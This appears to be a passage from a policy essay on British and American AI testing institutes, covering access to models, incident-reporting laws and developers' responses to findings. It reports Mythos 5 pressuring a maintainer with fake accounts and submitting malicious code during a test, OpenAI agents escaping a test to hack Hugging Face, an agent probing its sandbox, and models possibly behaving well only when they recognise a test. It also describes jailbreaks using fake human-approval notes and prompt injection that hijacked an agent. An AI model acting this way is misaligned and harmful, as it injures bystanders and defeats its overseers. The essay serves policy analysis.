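The hardest case is a developer that replies within the hour, rejects the finding and releases the model the next day. The law could send such disputes to someone more senior. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the energy secretary on the safety of nuclear weapons sites, must send its recommendation to the president if it finds an imminent or severe threat. The board is small enough for a useful comparison. ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026) reports $42 million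 for 2026 and a request for 120 staff. But the president can close a weapons plant, while a British minister told that a developer had rejected a finding could not stop the release.

A waiting period would give the government time to act. The law could bar a developer from releasing a model until AISI has had it for 30 days and the developer has answered any serious finding. The developer could then go ahead. American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days, and the government has to go to court if it wants to block the merger.

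A waiting period is weaker than a licence, because the release goes ahead if officials do nothing, even when testers are scarce. But it would still delay harmless models, and it would help only if somebody could use the time to get a court order or pass an emergency law. It matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

### The Great American AI Act

The closest American proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that had trained a frontier model would have to hire one and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

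The auditor would judge whether the company was doing enough about catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would send CAISI a report with any corrective actions it recommended. Within 30 days of the audit, the company would have to tell CAISI what it had done or intended to do in response, and attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether that was adequate. Two weeks later, the company would have to tell the auditor what actions, "if any", it had taken.

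Those two words leave the company free to decline the advice. It could tell CAISI that it planned to do nothing, attach its auditor's opinion that this was dangerous, and still comply with the duty to respond. One clause requires CAISI to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and a bold director might use it to make some advice compulsory. But the clause appears in a list of rules about auditors, so a company would challenge that reading in court.

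The signed opinion is still a clever feature. A company can fill a reply with vague promises, but it would have to send them to CAISI together with an expert's view of whether they were enough. The auditor would need some courage to criticize a company that is also its customer, though licensing rules on conflicts of interest would help. The draft also weakens the auditor's incentives by protecting it from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe follows.

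Under the draft, a company that failed to file its report after a regular audit could be fined up to $1 million a day. An auditor might also discover between audits that a model had become more dangerous than anyone thought. The auditor would then have to warn CAISI within seven days, and the company would have another seven days to respond, but the draft sets no fine for failing to respond. The attorney general could ask a court to order a response, though that would probably take longer than a week. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by adding one line.

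The public would see little of this. The draft exempts the audit reports from freedom of information law and has CAISI publish only summaries that combine the findings. A company that rejected its auditor's advice would have to explain why to CAISI, but not to customers, journalists or most members of Congress. This would remove much of the embarrassment that gives the NTSB and the Climate Change Committee their influence.

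The draft would require the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These rights would not guarantee that CAISI's view prevailed, but officials could no longer settle questions about frontier models without involving the people who test them.

### Incident reports in California and New York

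Two states have already passed laws that require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A tester who sees a model just before release could easily miss these risks.

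New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives AI developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and so has some experience with large companies that resist oversight.

Both laws help outsiders see what is happening by having companies report incidents to the state, but companies have no duty to respond if officials send back advice. Neither office has a general right to test models, so both depend heavily on what developers notice and choose to call an incident.

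| Arrangement | What the law requires | Deadline | Who receives it | Fine for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommendations | The transportation secretary answers each recommendation | 90 days | The board, which publishes it | None |
| Climate Change Committee | The government answers the yearly progress report | 15 October | Parliament | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, regular audit | The developer reports its response to the auditor's advice | 30 days | CAISI | Up to $1 million a day |
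| Great American AI Act draft, urgent warning | The developer reports what it will do | 7 days | CAISI | None listed |
| SB 53 (California) | The developer reports critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer reports safety incidents | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

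The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report. The federal draft would count any loss of control of a frontier model, and any failure of the measures meant to reduce its risks.

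In that respect the draft is stronger than California's law, but it would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate what happens after a model is released, so courts would have to decide how much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained in force. CAISI's new status, the audits and the limits on state law would all expire three years after the bill passed unless Congress renewed them, so a company that disliked its auditor's advice might only have to wait for the audits to end.

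## Does voluntary access last when someone wants to withdraw it?

In Britain, some developers were slow to give the AI Safety Institute the access they had promised. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, they had agreed to let governments test new models before release. The next year, according to Professional Security, the Commons science committee reported that the institute could not access some of those models. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

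By July 2026 Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament that AISI was receiving the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Outsiders mostly had to rely on ministers' statements about this access. When an MP asked in January which companies' latest models AISI had seen in advance, Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

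### The White House request of September 2026

The first sign of trouble came in June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that it gave the company 90 minutes to stop every foreign national from using its Fable 5 model. The reason is disputed. HSF Kramer points to reports that users could get around the model's safeguards, while the Council on Foreign Relations notes a rival claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. If the rival claim is right, American developers had learned that they could lose a product by sharing it abroad without permission.

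On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told ministers that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Narayan answered with a plan to make Britain less dependent by securing more chips, buying them from more suppliers and specialising in a few technologies. This would take years. The Commons science committee warned the same week that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

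In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations. Only American testers had examined it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute (AISI) before. AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model that same week, even though OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities as "critical".

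On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the three models launched that week, though neither company confirmed this.

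The same policy may have earlier kept AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 before its release. The White House could have made the request before that release, although news of it broke about three weeks afterwards. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes Anthropic's omission of AISI to the request. If these accounts are right, AISI missed pre-release testing of four models in one month.

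On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Reuters repeated the story but got no immediate comment from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The usual figure of 17 days for the episode is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the restriction itself may have lasted longer. The reversal came too late for pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which had been out for at least five weeks by then, and of the other three models, which had also been released.

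### What each side gave as its reason

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that can find flaws in American government software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and every extra team with access gives spies another target.

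The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's test of Astra a few weeks earlier seems to contradict this, as does a British minister's statement to the Lords, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before their launch. The official could still be right if American testers had finished testing all three models first.

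When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment on the request. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

The Telegraph credited the reversal to Narayan's private lobbying. If that is right, he deserves some praise, but access that a minister has to win back this way is not very secure. Two days after the reported reversal, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

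### Goodwill and foreign pressure

Anthropic may have had its own reason to avoid AISI. On 4 August the institute published an embarrassing report on Mythos 5, which had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. A company in that position might quietly stop inviting the testers back, and a month later AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

But Anthropic kept working on the case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the company published its own investigation on 23 October, at the same time as a new one from AISI. A company trying to get away from its testers would be unlikely to do this. American pressure better explains what happened in September, and there is little sign that either developer wanted to leave the voluntary system.

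Their goodwill did not help much, because the consequences were so unequal. A company that disappointed AISI would have had an awkward phone call, while one that ignored the White House could have faced another order like the one in June, which covered every foreign national. Most of AISI's staff are foreign nationals under American law.

So in September, a company seems not to have protected voluntary access against its own government. This is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer had something to hide and wanted to keep AISI out for its own reasons. Access could hold up better or worse in that case, because the developer would have no White House request to blame.

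A legal right of access might have made the American pressure harder to apply, though it would not have removed it. The White House made a request, and a company can easily drop a favour to a foreign government when its own government asks. Had British law required access, the company would have had to think harder before agreeing, and it could have told the White House that it had no choice. The administration would then have had to decide whether to issue a formal order against an ally.

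American reviewers could also cut AISI's testing time without banning anything. Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before launch, and the US government uses the full 30 days that the June executive order allows. If AISI can't start until the US review ends, it gets 15 days, which leaves little time for anything beyond its automated tests. The British government could still truthfully say that AISI had tested the model before release, even if AISI had run only those automated tests.

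RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that people now routinely refer to AI models as "capabilities", a word with military connotations, and that the British and American institutes have both moved from "safety" towards "security". This has helped AISI, because ministers pay attention to security. But governments are used to limiting what they share with allies when they see it as a strategic asset.

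### What developers can hold back without refusing

A developer can also limit what testers learn while keeping its promises, most simply by giving them less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but was giving some of them less than a week with its newer o3 model. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Automated tests have become faster since then, but models have become harder to test because they can work on their own for much longer.

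A bigger gap is that promises about testing before release do not cover internal use. This gap grows as research speeds up. If models improve twice as fast as before, engineers who get a model two months before the public are ahead by what used to be four months of progress.

That example is close to what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found when Anthropic gave it access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

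Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers speed up too. This may well be a good reason, since few people who worry about fast AI progress would want a company to publish instructions for making it faster. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that made it look bad, and readers would have no way to tell the difference.

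METR had seen the evidence and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so voluntary access can produce criticism of the company that grants it. But METR could not let anyone else check its reasoning. Officials with security clearances could in principle read the full version without helping Anthropic's competitors, but under a voluntary system they too would need Anthropic's permission.

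### How well companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and scored each company on its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

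A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company with excellent security that it didn't discuss publicly would also have scored zero, so the study probably understates how many promises companies kept. The zeros are still a reason for caution about relying on such promises, because a company has little reason to spend money on keeping a promise that outsiders cannot check.

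An advantage of pre-deployment access is that AISI knows whether a model arrived, when, and with which safeguards switched off. The public usually doesn't know, mostly because the government chooses not to say, but ministers could change that by publishing a list.

The chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared new laws. In the late 1980s their trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety standards. Every member had to sign up, but for many years no outsider verified that members met the standards, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

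Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 American facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared members' toxic releases with those of chemical companies outside the programme, using figures that companies had to report to the government and weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Members tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved no faster and, if anything, more slowly.

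In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) made a better-controlled comparison, trying to separate the effect of joining the programme from the kind of company that joins. Using data on more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Members may have used the programme's reputation to deflect scrutiny.

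Voluntary AI testing may not follow the same course as Responsible Care, because AISI's staff examine the models, whereas Responsible Care left companies to police themselves. With only a handful of frontier developers, it is also much harder for one of them to go unnoticed. The chemical studies are more relevant to promises about what happens inside an AI company, such as how it secures its weights or supervises its own agents, than to whether the company gives AISI access to a model.

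In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies follow through on promises to police themselves. They looked at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had made this promise under a government policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. Short and Toffel checked whether compliance improved at the facilities that had made the promise.

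Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Those with a poor record, which regulators most want to reform, were less likely to keep it. Facilities that had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions were also less likely to follow through, perhaps because signing was enough to avoid punishment.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Scharpf's shadow of hierarchy applies to companies as well as government departments, because an industry has good reason to cooperate if it believes the alternative is a law it would like even less.

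Suppose early testing costs a developer £5 million in staff time and delay, and a strict law would cost it £200 million. If the developer believes that refusing to cooperate would make the law 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of refusing is £20 million, and it will hand over the model. If it comes to believe that refusing would make the law only one point more likely, the expected cost falls to £2 million, and a developer that cares only about money will refuse, even though the law would still cost it £200 million.

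The same calculation shows why cooperation is harder to sustain in a large industry. If there are 50 companies, one refusal hardly changes the chance of a law, so each company can hope that the others will cooperate. If there are only three leading labs, one refusal could make the front page and make a law more likely.

Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, found this pattern among European plastics and paper companies, which turned to self-regulation when EU legislation threatened them. In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The EU said it would consider legislation if they failed, but the deadline was ten years away, and the average in 2008 was still about 154 grams. The EU then set a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015, and the industry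 got below it in 2013.

Some of that later progress appeared only in official laboratory tests, which increasingly understated what cars emitted on the road. The recession and higher fuel taxes also pushed people towards smaller cars. The case still suggests that a distant, uncertain threat is weaker than a law with a deadline and a fine.

I think the theory can be reconciled with Short and Toffel's finding that explicit threats made companies less likely to keep their promises, if we separate a threat to regulate a whole industry from an offer of leniency to one company in trouble. Regular inspection also matters, because a threat of legislation does little if nobody would notice that a company had stopped cooperating.

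### Was the threat credible in Britain?

British ministers had been promising a law for some time. In July 2025, when an MP asked for compulsory testing before deployment, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A year later, a minister answering a similar question in the Lords instead mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill" and AISI's research (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A developer following these answers would probably have concluded that no strict law was coming soon.

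Britain still had its own threat of legislation going into the September episode, but it was weak. Narayan had refused to rule out legislation in the summer, but the government put forward its clause on inspecting AI companies only in October, after AISI had lost access and reportedly regained it.

A stronger British threat might not have been enough. In the earlier example, a British threat worth £20 million outweighs the £5 million cost of testing. But if defying the White House carries a one-in-ten risk of an export order that would cost the company £1 billion in sales, the expected loss is £100 million, and the company will do as the White House asks. Britain could change the result only by making a much larger threat or persuading the White House to withdraw its own.

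### Was it credible in the United States?

The American threat was far easier to believe, because the government had just carried it out with its June order against Anthropic. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration gave what Axios called the green light on 8 July.

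A White House official told Quartz (2026) that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. The center is a liberal think tank critical of this president, but the events support its reading better than the official's. OpenAI changed its plan for an open launch because the government asked.

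This should make access for American testers fairly secure for now. A developer that shut out CAISI or the National Security Agency would risk another 90-minute deadline for its next model. But Congress did not create this threat, and no published rule specifies what a company must do to avoid it. The president can use it for whatever he likes, including to keep British testers out, so the shadow of hierarchy protects only the access his government wants.

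Short and Toffel's findings also give a reason to doubt that companies will volunteer much information under this kind of pressure. A company may deliver its model on time and answer every question, while its engineers stop mentioning odd results that nobody has thought to ask about.

### What would settle the point

The most useful evidence would be a public record of access. For each frontier model, AISI could publish the date it received the model, the release date, whether it received a version with safeguards removed, and whether another government had asked for a delay. None of this would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. After a year or two, anyone could see whether companies still gave access when a launch was late or after AISI had published an embarrassing report. The record should also cover models that companies use only internally, even if the entry for most of them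 is "not provided".

Publishing the American framework would show whether what happened in September was a one-off. If the framework lets developers share models with allies after a fixed period, AISI can plan around it. If it leaves each case to officials, British access will depend on relations between the two governments at the time.

The EU could provide the best comparison, because its AI Office can demand access while AISI has to ask. If the White House tells developers to withhold a model from both, and they give it only to the AI Office, that would be strong evidence that legal powers make access last. If they refuse both, then even a law backed by fines in the billions cannot protect access against the developers' home government, and Britain would do better to seek an agreement with the US than to pursue legal powers of its own.

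We would learn more about the companies themselves from a case without any foreign pressure, in which a developer had a finished model, a rival about to launch, and a good commercial reason to skip AISI's tests. If several developers in that position still gave AISI their models in time for testing, defenders of voluntary access would have the evidence they now lack.

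## Do the units' findings change what companies and governments do?

A developer can give AISI a model in good time and then ignore whatever the testers find. If the developer acts on the findings, it can fix the model's safeguards, for example by training the model to refuse a request it used to answer, or it can delay, restrict or cancel the release. Companies have often fixed safeguards after hearing from AISI or CAISI. There is much less evidence that either unit has changed a release.

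### Flaws that companies fixed

The best-documented fixes date from 2025. That July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use sites its user has logged in to. CAISI's testers found two security flaws in it. According to OpenAI's account that September, its engineers first thought that other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique that hijacks an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let someone take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

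That was quick, but customers were already using the product. Testing before release should ideally have caught the problem.

AISI looked at whether ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would help someone make a biological weapon, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its rules, and some to more training for the classifiers that monitor conversations for signs of danger, but it did not say that it had fixed everything.

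Anthropic published a similar account the same month. The two institutes had attacked the classifiers protecting its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. In one attack, testers got past the classifiers by adding false notes saying that a human had already approved the conversation. In another, they disguised harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. This was a universal jailbreak, meaning that it got around the safeguards for many different requests. Anthropic said it responded by redesigning its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. That is about as much as testers with no power to require changes could hope for, because a redesign also protects against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

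The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what went wrong. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, or some of its findings may be missing because it works with agencies that run classified tests, and a company could not put a classified finding in a public document.

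None of this gives a success rate. When AISI published its first review of two years of testing, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain worked with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. His statement gave no figures. Companies' accounts seldom show whether they fixed a particular flaw before or after launch. Companies also choose what goes into a system card, and a flaw they fixed reflects better on them than one they chose to leave.

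The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, and more than seven hours in the second. Some developers were improving their safeguards while the institute was testing them, but they also had their own reasons to do so. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both thought their newest models might help people make biological weapons, and both had promised stronger safeguards in that case.

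### Fixes are easier than delays

AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined for that review, and developers released the models anyway. That wasn't necessarily reckless, because a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop most people, and no government has said how many hours would be enough. But the releases suggest that AISI's findings have mostly affected the condition models are in when they are released, rather than whether they are released.

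There is no clear public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of something AISI or CAISI found. The obvious explanation is that a delay costs far more than a quick fix. OpenAI needed one working day to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, while a company that delayed a frontier model by a month could lose a lot of revenue and its lead over a rival.

Delays may also happen without becoming public. Developers rarely announce launch dates far ahead, so a company that postponed a launch by ten days after a worrying call from AISI would have no reason to tell anyone. Or the testers may not yet have found anything bad enough to justify a delay.

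It is hard to tell whether the units' findings change companies' decisions. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Six days later, AISI published its own results, which reported a significant improvement on multi-step cyber-attack simulations. If AISI staff shared these results with Anthropic before the announcement, they may have influenced the decision. But Anthropic's own tests showed the same thing, so the company could have reached the same decision without AISI.

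The published results are easier to connect with what the British government did next. Within days, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Without its own testers, the government could have sent the same letter, but it would have had to rely on Anthropic's word.

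### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well several models could hack, with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. Some of the models took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. This is called a supply-chain attack, because the code can spread to every program that uses the project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

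AISI discovered the incident itself and published a report on 4 August, about a week after the date in the report's reference number. It then tightened security in its test environments and improved its monitoring. To investigate why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, testers replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm doesn't explain what it did.

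Anthropic did its own analysis and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the result is not clear evidence that a finding led to a better model. Anthropic may have made the models safer, or they may have become better at recognising a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass this one and still be dangerous.

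AISI already had a hint that its test environments were imperfect. In April its engineers put an AI agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, to see what it could learn about its surroundings. AISI reported on its blog that, despite the engineers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was a different weakness, because the agent learned things it shouldn't have known but didn't attack anyone. Still, an outside inspector who read the post might have asked what else could get into or out of the sandbox.

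No independent body seems to have had the job of investigating the incident. AISI wrote the report on its own incident, and the only other investigator was Anthropic, which had an interest in how people judged its model. In aviation, the NTSB investigates crashes but doesn't run an airline, so it seldom has to explain an accident of its own.

Parliament was slow to fill the gap. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had heard nothing definite until that week. In a 4 September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah asked four questions about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face but none about AISI's own incident, which had been public for a month. AISI gave evidence to MPs on 13 October, in the last of that day's three panels, according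 to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

AISI was more open about its mistake than many companies would have been, and it had no legal duty to publish anything. But Britain now wants developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. Britain could ask this of them more easily if the same rules applied to AISI. For instance, the National Cyber Security Centre could inspect AISI's test environments, or AISI and CAISI could inspect each other's.

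### The export controls of June 2026

Findings can also influence governments, which have more ways to stop a release. Over a few weeks in June and July 2026, the US government intervened in the release of three frontier models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order giving the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies a role in testing frontier models |
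| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5; The Wall Street Journal reports that the White House is reining in CAISI |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| Late June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| 8 July | The administration approves a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
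| 17 July | CNBC reports that the White House now decides which organisations get early access to the top models |

The Commerce Department issued the order blocking Anthropic's models, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people the president listened to. They included David Sacks, the former AI czar; Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and several business leaders. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, apparently had less influence than they did.

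CAISI had the technical knowledge, and its staff seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Politico did not name him among the seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response. He joined technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to the model.

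Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on any of this, and that the center mattered just as little when the administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it. That conclusion rests partly on unnamed sources, and people who lose an argument inside a government are often the most willing to talk to reporters. Fall's meetings might have mattered more than they appear to, because somebody had to judge whether it was safe to turn the models back on. If the government acted because users had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as one account says, then a technical finding did lead to the withdrawal of a model, though the finding doesn't seem to have been CAISI's.

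The US government had the power to stop a release and used it in June. Its experts seem to have had little say, even though they were in the same department as the officials who signed the order. This weakens the assumption, common among supporters of legal powers, that a government with such powers would act on its experts' findings. A statute could require the commerce secretary to obtain CAISI's written assessment before blocking a model and to give reasons for departing from it, but no such requirement applied in June.

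By July the White House was also involved in decisions that companies had previously made alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran programmes that gave selected partners early access to their most capable cyber models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reports that the government had to approve the partner lists, although the administration still called participation voluntary.

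### The halt to CAISI's publications

In June the administration had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. He supported the administration's focus on security but asked it to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

CAISI's best-known public reports were about Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that could make them act against their users. CAISI had no influence over DeepSeek, but an American company choosing a model could read the report and buy a different one. Budd argued that this kind of research helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

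A testing unit that can't publish loses this influence over customers. It also loses a way to pressure developers, who may fix a flaw faster if they expect to read about it in the news. CAISI could still tell a company privately what it had found, as it did with ChatGPT Agent.

Developers may not receive even private reports on the new classified tests. Budd's letter points out that the June order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. The NSA might have good reasons to withhold an assessment, for example if it would reveal how American spies break into computers. But developers can't fix flaws they don't know about, so if the government withholds enough of its findings, the tests will inform the government without making the models safer.

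### AISI's letter to the prime minister

In Britain, the prime minister asked AISI to publish its advice. The four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is dated Sunday 29 November. The next afternoon Burnham read two passages from it to the committee of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, and released the whole letter.

The AISI directors wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, but believed that if development continued as it was, AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it, according to the transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for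 much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

AISI had measurements to support its concern. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster. If AI could complete a one-hour task, then a year later it could complete one of nearly three hours at the old rate, or more than five hours if the length doubled every five months.

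The Prime Minister's Office announced several measures the same day, including the AI Cabinet Committee. Burnham wanted the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, and to offer its expertise to other countries. Two days later, Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Narayan was advising people to open a second bank account in case of an attack.

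The prime minister repeated the institute's conclusion in public, set up a committee and gave the institute an international task. That seems about as much influence as an advisory body could have, but none of the measures made a developer do anything. When the MP Liam Byrne asked whether the labs would go along with the principles, Burnham said that some people in the industry were also worried and thought intervention was needed. He didn't name a company that had agreed to the principles.

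### Did the letter cause the announcement?

The dates make it unlikely that the letter alone prompted the government to act. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, the day before the date on the letter, and he told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. Governments also normally need more than an evening to draft four international principles and create a Cabinet committee. The letter was probably part of a planned announcement, and the advice that mattered may have come weeks earlier in unpublished conversations.

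Burnham had also raised the subject before, at the United Nations in September, when he promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Donald Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

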